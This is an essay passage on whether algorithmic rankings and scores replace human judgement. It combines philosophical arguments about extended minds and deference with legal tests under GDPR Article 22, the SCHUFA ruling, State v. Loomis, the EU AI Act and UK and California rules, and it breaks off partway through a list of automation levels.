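The assessment in Dane County changed some of the court official's bail decisions, but few people would say that he had stopped judging the cases. He heard both sides and was free to ignore the printout. The loan officer who clicks "confirm" after four seconds does seem to have stopped. Most algorithmic mediation falls somewhere between these two, and one argument would put nearly all of it with the four-second officer:

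1. A person judges a case only if she controls which considerations she weighs.
2. A system that ranks or scores material fixes which considerations its user weighs.
3. If something other than the person fixes them, she does not control them.
4. So a person who decides from ranked or scored material does not judge the case.

Suppose a recruiter has 400 CVs for one job. Software ranks them, and she opens only the first twenty. She may read those carefully, but nothing in the other 380 can affect her choice. In her case, at least, it seems plausible that the software's influence amounts to replacing her judgement.

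### Does judging require control?

Someone else's control over what a person considers matters mainly when it removes information relevant to the question that person has to answer. In a jury trial, lawyers choose which witnesses to call and the judge may exclude evidence, yet the verdict is one of the clearest examples of human judgement. The jurors have to decide whether the evidence produced in court proves the charge, and they have all of that evidence. The recruiter has to decide whom to hire out of 400 people, but she has read only 20 of their CVs.

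People also constantly rely on reasoning they cannot follow. In *Inscrutable processes* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*), Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour and considers it normal. A patient could in principle study medicine to check her doctor's advice, but hardly anyone has the time, and that doesn't make the advice worse.

Ferreira distinguishes knowing what an instruction requires from knowing why it is a good one. A child who keeps away from a hot stove because she understands burns shows knowing conformity, while one who keeps away only because her parents said so shows mere conformity, though both avoid being burned. Similarly, a bank manager might follow software that sorts business loans into risk categories, partly by customer reviews, without being able to say why a business was put in its category. But if the categories are right often enough, sound businesses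 get loans, which is the point of the process. Ferreira concludes that guidance isn't inappropriate just because nobody can scrutinise its source.

This is a good defence of using the software, but it doesn't show that the manager judged the application. She approved the loan because of the category, much as the obedient child avoided the stove because of her parents. She may have decided, for good reasons, to trust the software, but she never decided whether this business would repay. Ferreira claims only that mere conformity leaves people's agency intact, because it lets them do things they couldn't do alone. That can be true of someone who has handed over her judgement on a particular question.

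People can also hand over only part of a question. A doctor who doesn't know how a scanner builds its images can still use them to judge what is wrong with a patient. Her case counts against the claim that judging requires control, while the bank manager's case suggests that it is sometimes fine not to judge.

Ferreira calls mere conformity second-best, mainly because people who don't understand a process can't extend it to new situations. A manager who notices that customer reviews count, but not how much they count, can't use that insight when the software is down. Some activities, perhaps including legal judgement, may need participants who understand the process.

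Ferreira also assumes that the process works, and says that we have to judge inscrutable processes by their outcomes. But the recruiter's firm will learn only how its new employee performs, not how any of the 380 unread applicants would have done. Ferreira adds that people who insist on their own understanding choose failure over success. That may be true of a patient without medical training, but the recruiter has other options, such as reading forty CVs drawn at random or sharing the pile with colleagues.

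### What a ranking leaves to its user

A score gives a person one more thing to consider, while a ranking removes from consideration whatever falls below the point where the person stops reading. A loan officer who sees a score of 0.13 still has the applicant's nine years of steady work in the file, and if he neglects them, that is his own doing. The claim that systems determine what people weigh is therefore much weaker for scores than for rankings.

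Even when an algorithm ranks the results, the user still types the query, chooses among the results, and can search again or ignore the list. During two American elections, Google users differed more by party in what they opened than in what Google showed them.

But people usually search again only when they suspect that something is missing. The recruiter knows that 380 more CVs exist, but not which of them would change her mind. A ranking therefore limits what its user chooses from. How much this matters depends on how much relevant material lies beyond that selection and whether the user has any clue that it is there.

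### Editors, librarians and clerks

Other people have always selected what we know. Editors chose the news, librarians chose the books, and clerks summarised files for busy officials. If selection by others replaced judgement, hardly anyone would ever have judged anything. Anyone who argues that software replaces judgement by selecting information must therefore show that it differs from these people in some way that matters.

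The number of people affected is a poor test of whether influence has replaced judgement. A newspaper with a million readers also selected what they read, and a ranking tool may serve only three people in one office.

Personal tailoring is a better criterion, although a good librarian tailors her suggestions too. When everyone gets the same front page, a critic can tell all its readers what the editor left out. When software makes a list for one person, that person may be the only one who ever sees it, so there may be no critic to point out what is missing.

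An algorithm's influence matters more when its criteria are hidden. In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, Karlan describes Hallie, a hiring manager who wants to treat all her applicants fairly. Software cuts more than 250 CVs to fifteen, and she interviews six people. When she asks how the software works, the company says this is a business secret. In another version, a human assistant makes the cut, and Hallie notices that the people selected have white-sounding names and degrees from elite private colleges. When she asks why, the assistant talks about hiring the "right kind of people". Appalled, she throws the selection out. Karlan argues that Hallie can hold an assistant or a friend to account for advice, but not an opaque algorithm. With the algorithm, she is therefore more likely to make a decision that goes against her own values, which Karlan calls an inauthentic decision.

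The assistant in this story is unusually frank. A more careful one would have talked about "communication skills", and might have believed that was the reason. If her licence permits it, Hallie can also test the software as one can test the credit model, by changing the names on the CVs and running it again. The contrast between people and software is therefore less sharp than Karlan makes it. The important thing is that the user can find out enough about the criteria to correct for them, which she often can't do with a secret commercial filter.

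Many decision-makers may also use the same system. Suppose ten recruiters each overlook a strong applicant half the time. All ten will overlook her about once in 1,000 times if they use separate assistants whose mistakes are unrelated, but half the time if they share one ranking. This difference matters greatly to the applicant, but sharing a ranking doesn't make any recruiter exercise less judgement than using a separate assistant would.

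### Four marks of replacement

Since neither control nor the presence of software settles the matter, it helps to look for more specific signs that a system has replaced someone's judgement. There are four plausible ones:

- **Sensitivity:** another ranking, equally easy to defend, would have changed the result.
- **Missing reasons:** the person can't give reasons of her own for the result.
- **Lack of reach:** she could not have got at what the system left out.
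- **Bypassing:** the system works by getting around her reasoning, not by giving her something to reason about.

The recruiter's case is a clear example of sensitivity. Suppose a second, equally good ranking keeps twelve of the people in her top twenty and replaces the other eight, so that the two lists contain 28 people in total. If she reads carefully and her preferences are stable, she will hire the same person from either list only if her favourite of the 28 is on both. If each of the 28 is equally likely to be her favourite, the chance of this is 12/28, or 43%, so the choice of ranking changes the hire more than half the time. It would change the hire less often if the people on both lists tended to be the strongest.

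She has her own reasons for preferring her choice to the other nineteen candidates, but none for rejecting the 380. She could open any of their CVs with a click, but reading all 380 at five minutes each would take her about 32 hours. Nothing bypasses her reasoning unless she starts to treat a high rank as proof of merit.

Satellite navigation almost entirely replaces a driver's judgement about her route. If asked why she turned left at the church, she can only say that the device showed a left turn. She could look at a map, but it wouldn't show the traffic. Another program might send her by another road, but she would still arrive where she wanted to go. She has usually lost nothing she cares about, because she chose the destination, chose to use the device, and will soon know whether it worked. Over time, though, a driver who hands over every route may become less able to find her own way.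 *Self++* (2026) cites research by Dahmani and Bohbot that linked heavy reliance on GPS to weaker spatial memory.

A judge who reads her clerk's memo keeps most of what the driver gives up. In a close case, a different but equally competent memo might have led her to rule the other way. But she can check the file and question the clerk, and the memo influences her through reasons she can examine. It is less clear whether those reasons are her own. They can be, even if the clerk thought of them first, provided that she would change her mind if they turned out to be false. A lawyer could test this by raising an objection that the memo doesn't discuss.

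Some courts deliberately leave the reasoning to others. Ferreira mentions the legal scholar Yoav Dotan's term "avoidance deference", which describes a court accepting another court's result without engaging with its reasoning, sometimes because it doubts its own expertise. A judge who treated the memo this way would have no reasons of her own about the case, although she had access to everything she needed to form them.

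In a card force, a magician invites someone to take any card but times the movement of the pack so that the intended card meets her fingers. This bypasses her judgement entirely. The other 51 cards are usually within her reach, and different timing would have given her a different one. She can't give a reason for taking that card, but she couldn't have given one for a free pick either.

| | Sensitivity | Missing reasons | Lack of reach | Bypassing |
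|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter with ranked CVs | Often | For rejecting the 380 | In practice | No |
| Driver with satellite navigation | For the road, not the destination | For the route | For traffic data | No |
| Judge with a clerk's memo | In close cases | Only if she adopts it unexamined | No | No |
| Forced card | Yes | Yes, but a free pick needs none | Usually not | Yes |

The marks conflict most in the cases of the magician and the driver. The magician bypasses the spectator's reasoning but replaces no judgement, because people do not deliberate over playing cards. The navigation device replaces the driver's judgement of the route almost completely without bypassing her reasoning. Bypassing is therefore a better sign of manipulation than of replaced judgement.

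Two cases from Karlan further separate these two wrongs. Georgia, a graduate student, searches for articles on whether to leave philosophy for law. In one version, law schools have secretly paid to push favourable articles up her results. In the other, nobody has paid, and the ordinary ranking happens to produce the same articles. Karlan resists the conclusion that the innocent search has the same standing as the secret scheme. That seems right about the law schools, which set out to steer her. But Georgia reads the same pages and reasons in the same way both times, so she exercised judgement in both versions or in neither. In both, she lacked the broad sample of views she wanted.

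Sensitivity alone can't show that an influence has replaced someone's judgement, because too many ordinary influences meet that test. A jury might have reached another verdict if the defence had hired an equally able lawyer with a different style, but it would be odd to say that the lawyer had replaced the jury. Sensitivity does measure how much depends on the selection. If every sensible ranking of the 400 would lead to the same hire, it made no difference this time that the recruiter ignored the rest. Reach indicates whether she could go back and consider the others.

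Of the signs that a person's judgement has been replaced, a lack of reasons comes closest to replacement itself, because deciding, as a mental act, means settling a question for reasons. Each question has to be checked separately for this sign. The recruiter judged which of the twenty candidates to hire, but the software settled which twenty had a chance. Calling the hire either her decision or the machine's leaves out one of these facts.

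When an AI writes a fluent summary of a candidate, it is harder to check whether the recruiter's judgement is her own, because she can repeat the summary's reasons without having weighed them. Her manager could test this by telling her that one of the strengths in the summary was a mistake. If she sees no need to look at the CV again, she probably hadn't weighed the reasons herself.

### Tools as parts of a mind

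The argument from control also assumes that the ranking is separate from the person, which some philosophers would question. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes together. Giving a shape a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds with a button, including the time to choose the button, and about 1,000 in the imagination. Players often press the button just to see whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers say we should count this as thinking, because we would if the same process happened in the brain.

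Clark and Chalmers extend the claim to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street", and goes. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They list four features that make his case convincing: he consults the notebook constantly, can easily get the information, accepts it automatically, and consciously endorsed it at some time in the past. They are unsure whether the last is necessary.

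If the ranking were part of the recruiter's mind in this way, nothing outside her would have determined what she considered. *AI as IA* (2025) sets out a similar defence of people who take moral advice from AI. On this view, when the AI reasons about ethics, its user also does so authentically, because the AI has become an extension of his mind.

The best-known objection comes from Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, which opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that a close connection between two things doesn't make one part of the other, just as nerves trigger muscles without being parts of them. They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. Showing that a notebook is part of a mind would require an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that a cognitive process must involve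 states whose meaning, unlike that of ink on paper, doesn't depend on social convention.

The joke is a little unfair to the original argument, which rests on what the notebook does for Otto and not just on how often he carries it. But the objection still partly applies to the four features, since three of them describe how Otto is connected to the notebook. Whether doing the same job is enough depends on how finely one describes the job. "Storing an address for later use" fits both memory and notebooks, while a detailed account of how people recall and forget would fit only memory. Sterelny takes a middle position, treating extended minds as the limiting case of something much more common, the supports people build around themselves to help them think.

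Even someone who accepts the extended mind thesis should hesitate to count the recruiter's ranking as part of her mind. The ranking is always available and easy to use, but she never endorsed the judgement that the applicant in 21st place was worse than the one in 20th. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people should not automatically accept what a language model produces, so a model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". The same applies to rankings. If the recruiter checks the list critically, it is more like a colleague's opinion than her own memory. If she accepts it without thinking, it comes closer to being part of her mind, but uncritical acceptance is the reason we suspected that the software had replaced her judgement.

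Hernández-Orallo and Vold drop the requirement of automatic acceptance in their idea of "AI extenders". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers this approach but warns that such tools, unlike notebooks, adapt. Users may lose the skill that the tool extends, come to depend on the tool, or be manipulated through it.

### Tools that someone else runs

Otto wrote his own notebook, whereas a company runs the recruiter's ranking and can change it. This difference doesn't in principle stop the ranking from being part of the recruiter's mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that someone's beliefs might lie partly in a secretary, an accountant or a favourite waiter, given enough trust, reliance and access. They thought the Internet of 1998 would usually fall short, except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, an exception that covers far more people today.

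Other people's interests are a more serious obstacle. Parsell (2006) reports Sterelny's argument that the shared world outside our heads is full of deliberate deception, so people have to guard against what they find there rather than accept it automatically. Parsell replies that this need not take extra mental effort, because people can offload the guarding too. The recruiter might rely on an outside auditor who tests the ranking every month, although she would then have to trust the auditor.

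In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett argues that writers on the extended mind have been too optimistic. They compare our tools to a spider's web, which serves the spider that built it. A cuckoo chick in a warbler's nest is just as good a comparison, since its calls and gaping mouth get the warbler to work for the cuckoo. The more of our thinking we do outside our heads, the more places others have to interfere with it. *Hostile Scaffolding* (2023) gives the real example of electronic gambling machines, whose design exploits, for someone else's benefit, players' ordinary ability to think with the help of things around them.

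Adams and Maher (a different Adams) suggest a condition in *Cognitive Spread* that might separate good cases from bad. They deny that the argument for extended minds commits a fallacy, but hold that thinking spreads across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its states mean. An address book that someone keeps on a company's server could meet this condition, because she wrote the entries and corrects them. A secret ranking would probably not meet it if the recruiter can't correct it and the company won't take responsibility for the ranking's mistakes.

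Who owns a tool therefore seems less important than who can change it and whether the user would notice. Suppose the ranking company begins to favour applicants who pay for promotion and doesn't tell its customers. The company has then misled the recruiter or, if the software counts as part of her mind, altered part of her thinking without her knowledge, which sounds worse. Clark and Chalmers recognised that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On either view, the recruiter didn't choose the new criterion, and counting the software as part of her mind doesn't give her control over it.

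## Where the law draws the line

A system can replace part of a recruiter's judgement, but a court has to rule that a rejected applicant either was or wasn't subject to an automated decision, because it can't grant her part of a right. Lawmakers and judges have therefore had to choose a boundary, and each of their definitions of an automated decision is in effect a proposal about where human decision-making ends.

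The definitions use three kinds of test. A presence test depends on whether any person took part. A weight test depends on how much the software's output determined the result. A review test depends on whether the person involved had the knowledge, information and authority to reach a different answer, and used them. A single law can combine these tests, and judges can start with one and end up applying another.

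### Article 22 and token reviewers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

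The EU's data protection authorities say in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A bank therefore can't escape the article by paying someone to click "confirm", even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Human oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If software only makes a recommendation, and a person considers other factors before deciding, the decision is not solely automated.

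The test under the guidelines is therefore whether a person reviewed the decision, not merely whether one was present. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed because it suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the judges were not convinced that the staff's role had been much more than symbolic. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a fine of €825 million on Uber to the same article.

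### The SCHUFA judgment

The guidelines assume that the decision happens at the point of human review. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had to consider whether it could happen earlier, in another company's computer system.

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks and other businesses. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group has. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method. It would not reveal which facts it had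 counted or how much each mattered, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under Article 22. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

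In December 2023 the CJEU answered yes. The judges took Article 22 to impose three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The regulation doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and Article 22 covers acts that affect people significantly without changing their legal position. The judges thought this broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
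2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score from personal data, and nobody disputed that this was profiling, the regulation's term for evaluating a person by automated means.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges relied here on the finding that a low score nearly always led to refusal.

The ruling applies where the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no automated decision. She might be entitled to one from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the two companies could avoid a duty that a single company would have had.

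In our example, the judgment places the decision with the credit agency instead of the loan officer. No officer takes part in calculating a score, so every computed score meets the second condition, however carefully someone reads the file afterwards. Although the judges started from the word "solely", the outcome therefore depends on the weight the bank gives the score, that is, whether the bank nearly always follows it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* accordingly reads the ruling as covering decisions in which bank staff took part but followed the scores almost every time.

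The majority in *Pintarich* had looked for a mental process, while the CJEU looked for a serious effect on the applicant. A score can have that effect even if the software only selects an outcome, and the CJEU did not suggest that SCHUFA's software had reasons for its result.

### Objections and a later ruling

The judgment is somewhat hard to reconcile with the bank's own part in the decision. The agency in our example sends every bank the same figure, 0.13, but each bank chooses the threshold that determines whether this leads to a refusal.

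In the Verfassungsblog article, Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but raises a related difficulty. The same credit score could be a decision when one bank relies on it alone but not when another treats it as one factor among several. Yet some of the agency's duties to inform people apply before it processes their data, when it can't know how every customer, whether a bank, landlord, employer or insurer, will use the score.

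Genicot suggests that one solution would be to treat every credit agency's score as a decision. He points to the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, which makes agencies disclose a person's score and the key factors that lowered it, whatever anyone later does with it. Such disclosure would have given OQ much of what she wanted. But disclosure is a lighter duty than Article 22 imposes, since Article 22 forbids the decision unless an exception applies. An agency could reasonably accept a duty to explain every score but object to a ban on scores that nobody follows.

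The lawyers Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, dispute the factual basis of the judgment. In their experience, agencies' contracts usually require lenders to consider factors other than the score. They therefore think the CJEU relied on "a questionable premise", and that claims about the judgment's effect on all AI tools go too far. But a contract is weak evidence of what a lender does, just as a bank's policy of human review wouldn't show that our officer spent more than four seconds on a file. The finding about German banks came from the Wiesbaden court, and the CJEU did not test it. Another court with better evidence about another lender could reach a different result without contradicting the judgment.

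Boardman and Lölfing also think the ruling might not apply to cases that pose no risk of a gap in protection. If our bank had trained its own credit model, it could explain the score itself, and the applicant would not need to seek an explanation from a second company. The judges' argument about the wording of Article 22 would still apply, but their argument about its purpose would be weaker.

The CJEU left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring with proper safeguards. If it did, the scoring could continue under one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, partly because the German provision covers the use of credit scores but not their creation.

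In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the CJEU decided what kind of explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. Our applicant's agency could meet this standard by telling her that without the missed payment her 0.13 would be about 0.06. If an agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

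### Weight in a Wisconsin sentence

American judges had already arrived, through different reasoning, at a test of how much weight an algorithm's output carries in a decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had linked to a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report that included high risk scores from COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores, ruled out probation and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

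Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS score because the program's owner kept its calculation secret. The Wisconsin judges upheld his sentence but limited how courts may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

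It is hard to know whether a judge has followed this rule. The trial judge in the case said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. He may have been right, but nobody can check by repeating the sentencing without them. A judge who has seen a high score can nearly always find other factors in the file that support the same conclusion. Requiring the judge to name those factors ensures that they exist, but does not show that they influenced the sentence.

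*Loomis* and SCHUFA also measure a score's weight differently. The CJEU looked at what usually happens across many loans, while the Wisconsin judges looked at what settled one person's sentence. Suppose an official follows a risk score only in close cases, which make up 5 of every 100. Under the SCHUFA approach, the score would probably not be a decision, because it doesn't lead to the outcome "in almost all cases". But it is the determinative factor in each of those five cases. If a rule like the one in *Loomis* had applied to bail, the Dane County official who called a case close and went along with the assessment would have broken it.

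### Systems that don't influence the outcome

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems based on how much weight they carry in a decision. It lists sensitive uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, and normally treats systems built for them as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. For example, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

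Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify by performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, checking for departures from earlier decisions, or doing a preparatory task. The preamble's examples include programs that sort incoming documents, spot duplicate applications or help staff search files.

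"Preparatory" can cover a lot in that list. The program that wrote a one-page digest for our loan officer might pass for a file-handling tool. But if it left out the applicant's nine years in her job, it influenced the outcome more than many scores would. A maker that considers only the type of task could miss this, although it should also consider the effect, because the system must pose no significant risk.

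A credit model can't use the exemption, because Article 6(3) doesn't apply to systems that profile people. The high-risk duties for systems on this list, including credit models, don't begin until December 2027. EU lawmakers changed the timetable in an amending law they adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

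### The quality of review in Britain and California

The UK kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

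The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, also loosened the restrictions that apply when a decision is found to be automated. An organisation no longer needs a contract, consent or a specific law to automate a decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. It must still tell people about the decision, and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

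The UK regulator's *Guidance on AI and data protection*, written under the earlier wording, describes real involvement in more detail. Reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. This is a sensible use of the agreement rate, because frequent agreement doesn't prove rubber-stamping, as the Dane County trial showed, but does give the regulator a reason to ask for other evidence.

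California's privacy agency first proposed to regulate automated decisions according to how much weight a person gave the technology's output, but its final rules depend on whether a person reviews that output. An early draft covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision, such as a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. The agency dropped this after long consultations. The final regulations, in force since January 2026, cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

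Under the early version, a careful officer who gave the score a lot of weight would have left the bank within the rules. Under the final one, the same officer takes the bank outside them. (Federal law covers much of the data that American banks use for loans, and the Californian statute exempts it, so for a real bank the comparison is partly hypothetical.)

In September 2026, California also banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. Any such ban applies only if no person took part in the decision, so its effect depends on how much a manager must do to count as taking part.

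### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which it sent to the Council (representing member states' governments) on 20 November 2025. Its version of Article 22 replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It also said that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. Neither change affects what counts as solely automated. Their main effect would be to make such decisions easier to justify, for example when a bank refuses loans by software alone.

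Governments have resisted the first change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, reported that an early Council text appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. A May draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) again begins with the individual's right. But its preamble keeps the Commission's point that, for contracts, a controller may automate a decision that a person could also make. It adds that when several automated methods would work equally well, the controller should use the least intrusive.

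The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position. A draft by two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that national leaders want a deal before the end of the year. Until both institutions adopt a common text, the current Article 22 and the SCHUFA reading of it remain the law.

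### Three versions of the loan

Suppose our bank receives 100 applications in a month, and 40 of them score above its threshold for refusal. In one version of the process, the loan officer confirms every recommendation after four seconds. In another, he rejects the recommendation in ten cases. In a third, he never sees a score or a recommendation. The software sorts the applications from lowest to highest predicted risk, and he works through them in that order, reading each file properly before he decides. For simplicity, suppose he grants every loan he considers and the month's lending budget runs out after the 60th. The other 40 applications lapse, and each applicant receives an automatic letter.

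The table applies the tests to each version as if all the laws covered the bank.

| Test | Confirms every score | Overrides one in ten | Works from a ranked queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: did anyone take part? | Yes | Yes | For 60 applicants, not for the other 40 |
| Weight across cases, as in SCHUFA | Automated | Depends on which cases he overrides | Automated for the 40, if a lapse is a decision |
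| Weight in one case, as in *Loomis* | Score was determinative | Depends on his grounds in each case | Rank was determinative for the 40 |
| Review: guidelines on Article 22, UK, California | Automated | Human, if he really assesses the files | Human for the 60, nobody reviewed the 40 |
| AI Act: is the system high-risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The officer who confirms everything passes only a test that requires a human to be present, which the European guidelines reject. The officer who overrides one recommendation in ten is harder to classify. If all ten overrides turn refusals into loans, he refuses 30 of the 40 applicants whose scores are above the threshold, or 75%, which is hardly "almost all". If all ten turn loans into refusals, he refuses all 40. His override rate is the same in both cases, but the score would clearly count as a decision under SCHUFA only in the second. The CJEU set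 no minimum percentage, so whether a rate of 90% is enough would be arguable.

A test of how much weight the score carries and a test of whether a person reviewed the case can also give opposite results. An officer who studies every file, has an excellent model and agrees with it 99 times in 100 has reviewed the cases properly, though the score predicts nearly all his refusals. Another officer might reverse a quarter of the refusals at random so that his log looks independent. The score would then no longer lead to refusal in almost all cases, but he would have reviewed nothing. A legislature would need the weight test to protect applicants from a powerful score even when the reviewer is conscientious, and the review test to protect them from a careless reviewer even when the score is weak.

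The queue is a difficult case because nobody refused our applicant. Her score of 0.13 put her in 71st place, the money ran out at 60, and her application lapsed. The bank could say that it made no decision about her and had nothing left to lend. But the CJEU reads "decision" broadly to include measures that significantly affect people, and every applicant ranked below 60th lost the loan. If a court accepted this argument, her case would be more clearly automated than one in which an officer had confirmed the refusal. The court would have to extend the reasoning in SCHUFA, which concerned a score that a bank received, not the order in which it read its files.

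Hiding the score doesn't obviously help the bank in California either, because a reviewer there has to analyse the technology's output and this officer never sees it. The bank could argue that it used the output only to arrange his work and not to make a decision, but that argument would cover only the 60 files he read, not the other 40.

Now suppose the budget is large enough for all 100 applications, so the officer reaches our applicant on the last afternoon of the month. He is tired, he has just read 70 stronger files, and he turns her down. He might have lent to her if her file had come first. Under the European and British tests, this would almost certainly count as a human decision, because he took part, had the file and the authority, and saw no score on his screen. Of the laws compared here, only the AI Act clearly applies, because a system that ranks people by their predicted risk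 of default profiles them, whoever decides afterwards. Article 86 of the Act also lets people ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision based on its output, even if the decision was not solely automated. But the applicant would first have to find out that there was a ranking, and the bank could argue that it used the ranking only to set the reading order.

Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the focus of its coordinated enforcement in 2027. A recruiter who opens only the first 20 of 400 ranked CVs may review those 20 well, but the other 380 applicants could argue that they went through online recruitment without any human intervention, which is one of the two examples of automated decisions in the GDPR's preamble.

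## Comparing decision modes on a continuum

Between an officer who reads every file and one who confirms every score, a bank could fit any number of decision modes, each only slightly different from the next. This suggests an argument that the distinction between human and machine decisions is an illusion:

1. Decision modes form a series, from an official working alone to software that refuses people by itself, in which each mode differs only slightly from the one before.
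2. A slight difference can't turn a human decision into a machine decision.
3. So the modes at the two ends are the same kind of decision.

In one stretch of such a series, officers see the same score but spend different amounts of time on the file, from half an hour down to nothing in steps of one second. It would be silly to say that an officer who reads for 1,000 seconds decides the case and one who reads for 999 doesn't. But the two ends of the series can still differ, just as noon differs from midnight although no single second turns day into night. Philosophers use the term sorites argument, from the Greek word for heap, for reasoning that denies such a difference because no single step creates it. The name comes from an old puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time.

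The argument fails because small differences add up. Suppose an officer's chance of noticing that a missed payment belongs to someone else rises steadily from 0 with no reading to 90% after half an hour of reading (the figures are invented). Each second adds only 0.05 percentage points, too little for anyone to care about, but 1,800 seconds add 90.

Any sharp line across the series could have been drawn slightly to one side without much loss, but this is true of many useful lines. A country can set the voting age at 18 without believing that people become wiser on the day they reach it, and a legal test for automated decisions can be worth having even if some cases near its boundary could go either way.

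Day and night are also easy to compare because one quantity, the height of the sun, changes steadily between them. In the example of the officers, that quantity was reading time. But real decision modes differ in many ways at once, so anyone who places them on a continuum has to say what increases along it.

### Levels of automation

Engineers worked on this problem long before anyone automated loans by machine learning. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their scale of ten levels runs roughly as follows:

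1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
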